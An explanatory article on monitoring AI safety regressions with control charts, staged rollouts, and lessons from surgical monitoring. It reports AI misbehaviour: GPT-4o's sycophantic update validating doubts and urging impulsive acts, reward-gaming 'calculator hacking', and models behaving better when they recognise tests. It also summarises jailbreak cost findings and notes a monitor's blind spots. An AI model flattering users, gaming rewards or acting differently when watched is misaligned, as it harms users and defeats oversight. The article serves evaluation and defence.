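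On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide the bug, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A safety test that starts a new conversation for every prompt would also miss this kind of bug, because none of its sessions sit idle for an hour.

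On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company reverted the change on 20 April.

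Anthropic doesn't give the size of its tests, so it is unclear whether the original set was too small or covered the wrong tasks. Size alone could explain why the set missed the drop. If 10% of tasks change outcome between two versions, a paired test needs almost 700 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop. A single drop among many evaluations might also have been chance, though that is less likely because it appeared in both models.

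### Staged rollouts

In response, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for changes that might reduce quality. In a gradual rollout, a developer gives an update to a small share of users, often called a canary group, then to more users if nothing goes wrong. A soak period is the minimum time an update must spend at one stage before moving to the next.

A canary release works best as a controlled experiment. If the developer assigns users at random and compares the canary group with everyone else over the same days, a busy server or a news event affects both groups. Testing on volunteers or employees is weaker because they use the product differently. Anthropic's staff had also often used a different build from the public one, and the company said more of them would now use the public build.

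The rarer the harm, the larger the canary group has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 56 harmful replies per 100,000, a team needs about 14,000 labelled replies from the group, assuming the remaining traffic gives a precise rate for comparison. If the original rate is one in 100,000, the team needs about 800,000. A staged rollout limits how many people a bad update reaches, but it probably won't reveal an increase in the rarest and most serious harms.

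The soak period also has to be long enough for the fault to appear. The 2025 routing error stayed small for 24 days before the traffic change made it worse, so a one-week soak would have ended long before the increase.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests and done well in a trial with users, then withdrew it within days. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for mental health, so this incident is closer to a safety regression than either of Anthropic's.

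OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI was researching behaviour related to sycophancy but had no sycophancy test in its release process. It decided to trust the positive results.

A more careful statistical analysis of the same data would not have helped. Thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a control chart of user approval might have shown the regression as an improvement. OpenAI had also added those ratings to the model's training signals, so the update was partly optimised for the measure used to approve it. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

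The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. That gives expert testers a formal role in finding problems that nobody has thought to chart. Automated searches may also help find them. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, when OpenAI had no category for it. This is a single example involving a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how well an audit would find rarer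 ones.

### After an alarm

If an alarm concerns a severe harm, the team should restore the previous version before investigating. It should keep a private copy of the suspect version so that investigators can still test it.

For other alarms, the team starts with a confirmation run, testing the current version alongside the previous one under conditions as close as possible to the original run's. A normal result doesn't always mean a false alarm. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. If the fault might be intermittent, the team should repeat the test at different times and levels of load.

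Next, the team checks the judge against the frozen reference responses. If the judge is stable, the team splits the results by server, product, version and type of harm, and separates written refusals from interface-level blocks. Someone should also read the responses that changed, which is how OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's lower hate score to translation requests. In a separate test of GPT-5.5 on programming work, OpenAI grouped the flagged cases by what the user had wanted and what the model did wrong. This let OpenAI identify specific problems behind a slightly higher overall rate of misbehaviour, such as the model acting when the user had only asked a question.

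The team then compares the date of the shift with a log of everything that changed around that time. The log needs to include routine work, such as moving traffic between servers, as well as new models and prompts. A CUSUM gives an estimate of when the shift began, which is the last time its sum was at zero. In the earlier example, the alarm came in run 9, but the sum was last at zero after run 4, when the update took place.

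When an update combines several changes, the team should remove them from the new version one at a time and repeat the test after each removal. Adding each one alone to the old version can miss a problem that only appears when changes are combined. Suppose an update contains changes A, B and C, and the failure rate rises from 1% to 4% only when A and B are both present. Each change looks harmless when added alone, but removing either A or B brings the rate back to 1%. OpenAI suspects such an interaction in the sycophancy update, whose components had each looked beneficial. If A and B could each cause the whole increase alone, removing only one would not lower the rate, and the team would have to remove changes in pairs.

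When there are many changes, removing half at a time is quicker. If one of 16 changes is responsible, this finds it in four tests. The team can save money by testing only the prompts that flipped, but some of those will have flipped by chance, so the old version has to answer them again as well.

Removing a change can cause a fault. In 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for an occasional error in choosing tokens. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. A rollback therefore needs the same tests as any other update. If the rate returns to its baseline after a rollback, the team has good evidence that it found the cause.

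A rollback is sometimes sensible without that evidence. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

Finally, the team records every alarm, even those it could not explain, along with the evidence and any cause and remedy it found. Over time, it can use these records to count false alarms, see which kinds of update cause the most trouble, and write new tests. After the 2025 incidents, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. In 2026, it gave its automated code reviewer the change that had caused the forgetfulness bug, along with the related code. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

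## Does quality-engineering practice transfer to AI models?

Engineers developed control charts for production lines that make the same part thousands of times. AI developers, in contrast, replace their models every few months, deliberately change what the models should refuse, and retire old tests. They also face attackers who keep looking for new weaknesses. Some of these differences only require a different kind of chart, but others limit what any chart can detect.

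### Each release as a new process

A control chart compares new readings with earlier readings from the same process, but a release with new weights has no earlier readings. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in medicine in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*. They consider control charts suitable for "locked" models, which nobody modifies after approval, but call procedures for continual updating "still nascent". They also note that factory data are more uniform than health data, and that factories have more control over data collection.

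Treating successive releases as readings from one process works badly. On OpenAI's self-harm prompts, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave safe responses 92.6%, 96.1% and 98.7% of the time. An individuals chart based on those three scores would have a lower limit of 87.7%. GPT-5.5 could then have given unsafe responses to 12% of the prompts, more than nine times GPT-5.4's rate, without triggering an alarm. The limit is this low because the formula treats the earlier improvements as noise.

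It is better to chart the paired difference between each release and its predecessor. Rerunning an unchanged model shows how much of that difference could be noise. In tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, such reruns differed by up to 2.75 points. A non-inferiority margin then sets how large a decline is acceptable.

Ordinary control charts still work in the stable periods between releases, when a deployed model is effectively locked. Monitoring these periods matters because faults can arise in the software around the model, as Anthropic's 2025 routing error did. The periods are often short, but factories that make small batches of different parts handle a similar problem by plotting each reading as its distance from that part's own centre line, in standard errors, so one chart can cover many parts.

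Suppose one version of a model refuses 90% of 200 harmful prompts on average and its successor refuses 94%. The old version's last reading is 86%, which is 1.9 standard errors below its centre line. The new version's first reading after its baseline is 90.5%, which is 2.1 standard errors below its own centre line. Neither reading would trigger an alarm on a three-sigma chart, but together they would trigger Klein's two-in-a-row rule, and the team could look for a fault in the serving software that both versions share. Because each version has its own centre line, the team still needs a paired comparison to show that a release is permanently worse than the last one.

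### Changes that developers intend

A shift in the diameter of a factory part is almost always unwelcome, but a shift in a model's refusal rate may be what the developer wanted. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how often models fulfil unsafe requests, found that the share of requests fulfilled by Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 12% in Llama 2 to 35% in Llama 3. GPT-4o fulfilled 30%, more than any earlier version of GPT-4. That increase was consistent with the Model Spec, the more tolerant rules for model behaviour that OpenAI had recently published.

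A written forecast can separate intended changes from accidents, which control limits can't do. Suppose a new policy permits 40 of the 400 requests in a test set. If the model starts answering all 40, the refusal rate will fall by 10 points, as planned. If it falls by 14 points, the model has also started answering 16 requests that the policy still prohibits. Charting the other 360 requests separately makes this easy to see, because their refusal rate should not change.

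A change the developer intended may still be a safety regression by a customer's standards. For example, a school that uses the model for homework help may not want the more tolerant policy. The school needs its own specification limits and can't rely on the developer's statement that the model is behaving as designed.

### Tests that saturate

A test is saturated when models score so well that the test can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks, the set of difficult conversations used for the scores above, because its earlier "Standard" evaluations had become relatively saturated. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI also replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongReject, a public set of harmful requests, with harder conversations in which the attacker adapts over several turns.

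The GPT-5.5 system card lists further breaks. OpenAI removed two image tests because other evaluations covered the same harms, and stopped using two tests of whether a monitor can understand a model's reasoning, partly because of problems with grading. It also changed how it scores HealthBench, a test of health advice, to remove an advantage for long answers:

| HealthBench scoring | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Change |
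|---|---|---|---|
| Without length adjustment | 64.2 | 60.7 | −3.5 |
| With length adjustment | 50.9 | 56.8 | +5.9 |
| Adjustment starts with GPT-5.2 | 64.2 | 56.8 | −7.4 |

The last row shows what would appear on a chart if the team changed the scoring between the two models without rescoring the older one. An improvement would look like the largest decline in the table. OpenAI avoided this by recalculating the scores of older models.

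A bridging run does the same for a new set of prompts. While the old test is still in use, the team takes these steps:

1. Run both tests several times on the current version. This gives the new test its own centre line and control limits.
2. Run the new test on a few older versions, including one with a known weakness. If the new test doesn't detect the weakness, it isn't ready to replace the old one.
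3. Run both tests on the next release or two. If one test shows a regression and the other doesn't, read the responses to find out why.

The team shouldn't convert old scores into new ones with a fixed formula, because the two scores may move in opposite directions when a release improves on plainly worded requests but gets worse on elaborate jailbreaks. OpenAI's practice of rescoring earlier models covers much of the second step, but it works only while those models remain available.

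Replacing prompts gradually avoids a complete break in the series. A team could retire 100 of its 400 prompts every quarter and measure each quarter's change on the 300 that remain. Adding up those changes gives a continuous series, but their errors accumulate. If each quarterly change has an independent standard error of one point, the total after nine quarters has a standard error of three points. Occasionally comparing the current model directly with an old version corrects the accumulated error.

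Saturated tests are still worth keeping. If a model almost never fails a test, a few failures are strong evidence that something has broken, and false alarms are rare.

### Attackers who adapt

People who attack AI models learn from each other and from their own failures, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting steel rods. A fixed set of attacks can detect changes in the system but not improvements in attackers' methods, so the attack success rate on the chart can stay flat while the danger grows.

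By the definition used for safety regressions, an increase in danger without an update isn't one, but the developer still needs to know about it. A team can keep its fixed attacks and add a second series in which testers with the same budget write new attacks each quarter. It also needs to try the new attacks on a frozen model, such as a downloaded one that nobody updates, because a higher success rate could simply mean that the testers have improved:

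| Old attacks | New attacks | New attacks on the frozen model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed more often | Succeed more often | No change | The system has become weaker |
| No change | Succeed more often | Succeed more often | Attackers have improved |
| Succeed less often | No change | No change | The developer has fixed known attacks, but the system is no more robust |

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures how much it costs to find an attack rather than how often the attack succeeds. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and built a program that recombines them. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, then estimates what an attacker would spend to find one. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, and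 $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood the attacks, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

When attackers can choose their method, the cost of finding a jailbreak is a better measure than a fixed attack success rate, but it is harder to chart. In a simple model, each attempt costs c dollars and finds a universal jailbreak with probability q, so the average cost is c/q. If that average is $1,000, about 90% of searches will cost between $50 and $3,000, so one search per release couldn't reliably detect a halving of the average. A team that continued until it had found 100 jailbreaks could estimate the average with a standard error of about 10%. For the strongest models, the team may find no jailbreaks, and the result is then only a lower bound on the cost, as with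 a test run that has no failures.

The figures also depend on the attacker. FAR.AI assumes a low-effort attacker, and says that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models FAR.AI's program had failed to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says the effort needed varies widely by domain, provider and type of access. A single cost for each model could therefore hide a large drop in the cost for one domain.

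### Tests that models recognise

GPT-5.2 could recognise several traditional evaluations as tests, and a model that does so may behave better during them. If that effect stayed constant, the measured failure rate would be too low, but a chart could still detect changes. The chart becomes misleading if an update changes how often the model recognises tests. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts it recognises as tests and 5% of those it takes for real requests. If an update raises the share it recognises from 50% to 90%, the measured failure rate falls from 3% to 1.4%, even though users see no improvement.

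More realistic tests reduce the risk that a model can tell it is being tested. To test GPT-5.5 as a programming agent, OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions and simulated the responses of outside tools. Given a real session and a simulated one, GPT-5.4 Thinking identified the real one 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. A different model might be better at telling them apart, so the team should repeat this check for each release.

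A similar error occurs when a developer trains a model on the test prompts or close copies of them, because the score can improve without the model getting better at handling other requests. Keeping a private set of similar prompts offers some protection. If the public score rises and the private one doesn't, the private score is more trustworthy.

### Stable systems and severe failures

A system can be unsafe even when its chart is stable. Stability means only that the process performs "as well as the current system allows", according to the Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart*, a guide from the New South Wales health service.

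Averages can also improve while the worst outcomes become more common. Suppose an update lowers the overall rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.8%, but the share of harmful responses that are severe rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Severe responses then rise from one to eight per 100,000 responses, while a chart of the overall rate shows an improvement.

A separate chart for severe failures helps only if they happen often enough to show a trend. In OpenAI's replayed coding sessions, the rate of severity 3 misbehaviour, the second-highest level, was 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and nothing reached severity 4. At that rate, a weekly test of 400 sessions would find about two cases a year, so people need to review each one instead of waiting for a trend.

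The judge also has to rate severe failures as severe. OpenAI tested its monitor on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of severity 3 cases a score of at least 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. Since OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases scored 3 or 4, they could miss many failures of a new kind. OpenAI is developing further checks to flag unusual low-scoring cases for reviewers.

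### Risk-adjusted charts in surgery

Surgery is a useful precedent because patients vary much more than factory parts. Steiner, Cook and colleagues introduced a CUSUM that gives each patient their own baseline risk in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000). They tried it on records of 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998, of which 461 were followed by death within 30 days. From the first two years of data, they estimated risks of death from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the sickest.

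Without risk adjustment, the charts gave two misleading alarms. Trainee surgeons appeared to perform unusually well, with a patient death rate of 2.5%, and one experienced surgeon appeared to perform unusually badly. Both alarms disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had operated on easier cases and the experienced surgeon on harder ones. A chart of real conversations with an AI model could mislead in the same way if users' requests became easier or harder.

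The adjusted chart would give a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years at that centre. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would detect the change after 215 patients on average. A simpler chart that added up deaths minus expected deaths would take 485 at the same false-alarm rate. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, nevertheless suggest showing surgeons a simple running total, because it is easier to understand, and using a CUSUM in the background to generate the alarms.

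Steiner and colleagues warn that if the risk scores used for risk adjustment include subjective factors, surgeons can exaggerate their patients' risks and appear to do better than expected. A developer that rates the difficulty of its own test prompts could similarly exaggerate their difficulty, so it should estimate difficulty from past results and finalize the ratings before testing a new release.

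### Whether charts improve outcomes

Two large randomised trials have tested whether control charts make surgery safer, with conflicting results. *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) covered 155,362 patients in 40 French surgical departments, half of which received p-charts every quarter. In the departments that received charts, the rate of major adverse events, such as death or a repeat operation, fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the others (95% interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one fewer event for every 114 patients.

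*Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* reports on the American trial, which covered 237,704 operations in 29 hospitals. Adding weekly control charts to the usual surveillance led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the usual methods. Those investigations found many more infections where staff had departed from good practice. But the infection rate did not fall. It was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

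The French programme included much more than charts. Each department chose and trained two staff members to lead it, displayed the charts in operating rooms and held meetings about them. On average, departments recorded 20 changes to their procedures. Hospitals that followed the programme closely improved the most, although they may have been better at making improvements anyway. This extra work is a plausible explanation for the disagreement between the trials, because an alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The explanation isn't certain, because the trials also measured different outcomes.

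England has used CUSUM charts on a much larger scale. Since 2007, a group at Imperial College London has monitored deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures in about 135 hospital trusts, using roughly 16,500 charts. The group sets each chart's threshold to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) calculates that this would give about 17 false alarms a year across all the charts. The system produced 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013, so up to 19% may have been due to chance.

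After an alert, the risk of death fell by an average of 61% within nine months. Cecil and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the alerts worked. Alerts come after unusually bad periods, so rates would tend to return towards normal even if nobody acted. A developer that patches a model after every alarm will see the same pattern, and may credit a patch that had no effect. Running the unpatched version again alongside the new one would show whether the patch caused the improvement.

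*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined the findings from 154 alerts that the national regulator pursued. Hospitals identified care that could be improved in 69% of cases, and thought failings might have affected patients in 25%. Half the cases involved errors in how the hospital had coded its records, which are the equivalent of a faulty judge in AI evaluation. The study did not compare these hospitals with ones that had no alerts, where a careful review might also have found room for improvement. The median time between the chart crossing its threshold and the letter to the hospital was 15 weeks, during which many AI models would have had several updates.

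### Control charts for clinical AI

Hospitals also use control charts to monitor medical AI, mostly by tracking what goes into a model or how often people use it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested charts that detect unfamiliar medical images. The study measured how closely each image resembled the training images, then used three-sigma limits to flag individual images and a CUSUM to follow daily averages. The three-sigma limits caught 98% of CT scans of the wrong kind and 85% of children's chest X-rays among adult ones. In a simulation, the system detected a shift from adults' to children's X-rays within a day.

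These charts track only the inputs, so they can't detect a model update. The label-free method of Amoukou and colleagues can't either, for the same reason.

The Mayo Clinic has more experience with routine use. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes weekly monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms that run a combined total of more than 10,000 times a week. Control charts and a weekly email showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, someone had renamed a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. A chart of how often radiologists accepted or rejected results also revealed that a new user was responding to results from the wrong algorithm. These were faults in the surrounding system, and simple counts were enough to find them. Detecting incorrect output still depended on people reviewing the results.

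Statisticians have begun to study control charts for medical models that change. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated a CUSUM for models that predict patients' risks, including the effect of continual retraining. A Bayesian alternative could give similar results with well-chosen starting assumptions, but it took hours to run, while the CUSUM took seconds. Simulations can't show how either method would perform in a hospital.

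The FDA's rules for planned changes may be the most useful precedent for AI developers. Early approvals were for locked algorithms. *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* recounts that in April 2019 the agency proposed a framework for modifying AI devices after approval. One element was the "predetermined change control plan", which *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists* describes as a protocol for how a model will change while remaining safe and effective. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer states what it will change, how it will test the change and what risks it expects. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

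A developer of a general AI model could put its forecasts and margins into a similar plan before each update. Such a plan is easier to write for a medical device, which has a narrow purpose such as detecting strokes, than for a chatbot, which will receive requests that nobody listed in advance. Rules also don't guarantee good practice. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

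### Who uses control charts for AI safety

As of December 2026, no AI developer or government AI institute appears to have published a control chart of a safety metric. Companies may use them internally, and several publish data that could be charted this way, such as repeated scores on the same test. SecureBio's regular BioTIER runs come close, but they don't have control limits.

Some public charts resemble control charts but don't follow a single process. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* plot monthly security scores for AI companies. Each line shows the score of a company's best model in that month's top ten, with a gap if the company had none. A line can rise because a company released a second model, even if the first became less secure, so control limits on it would mean very little.

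Most advice on using control charts for language models comes from individual practitioners and concerns response quality more than safety. tianpan.co's *Continuous Production Eval* (2026) recommends control charts for live traffic, starting with lightweight structural checks on every response and adding model judges later. Kernel Crush (2026) applies the same idea to quality scores, but advises watching only for declines, on the grounds that a sudden improvement is fine. That would be a mistake for safety metrics, because a sudden rise in refusals can indicate over-refusal or a broken test.

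Researchers who build release gates have run into the same statistical problems as quality engineers but have not yet adopted their solutions. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and leave open how many repeated runs are needed to show that a model's behaviour is stable. Khan and colleagues' gate accepted two of eight candidate versions of their safety wrapper and rejected some of the others over differences of one or two unsafe responses in about 90.
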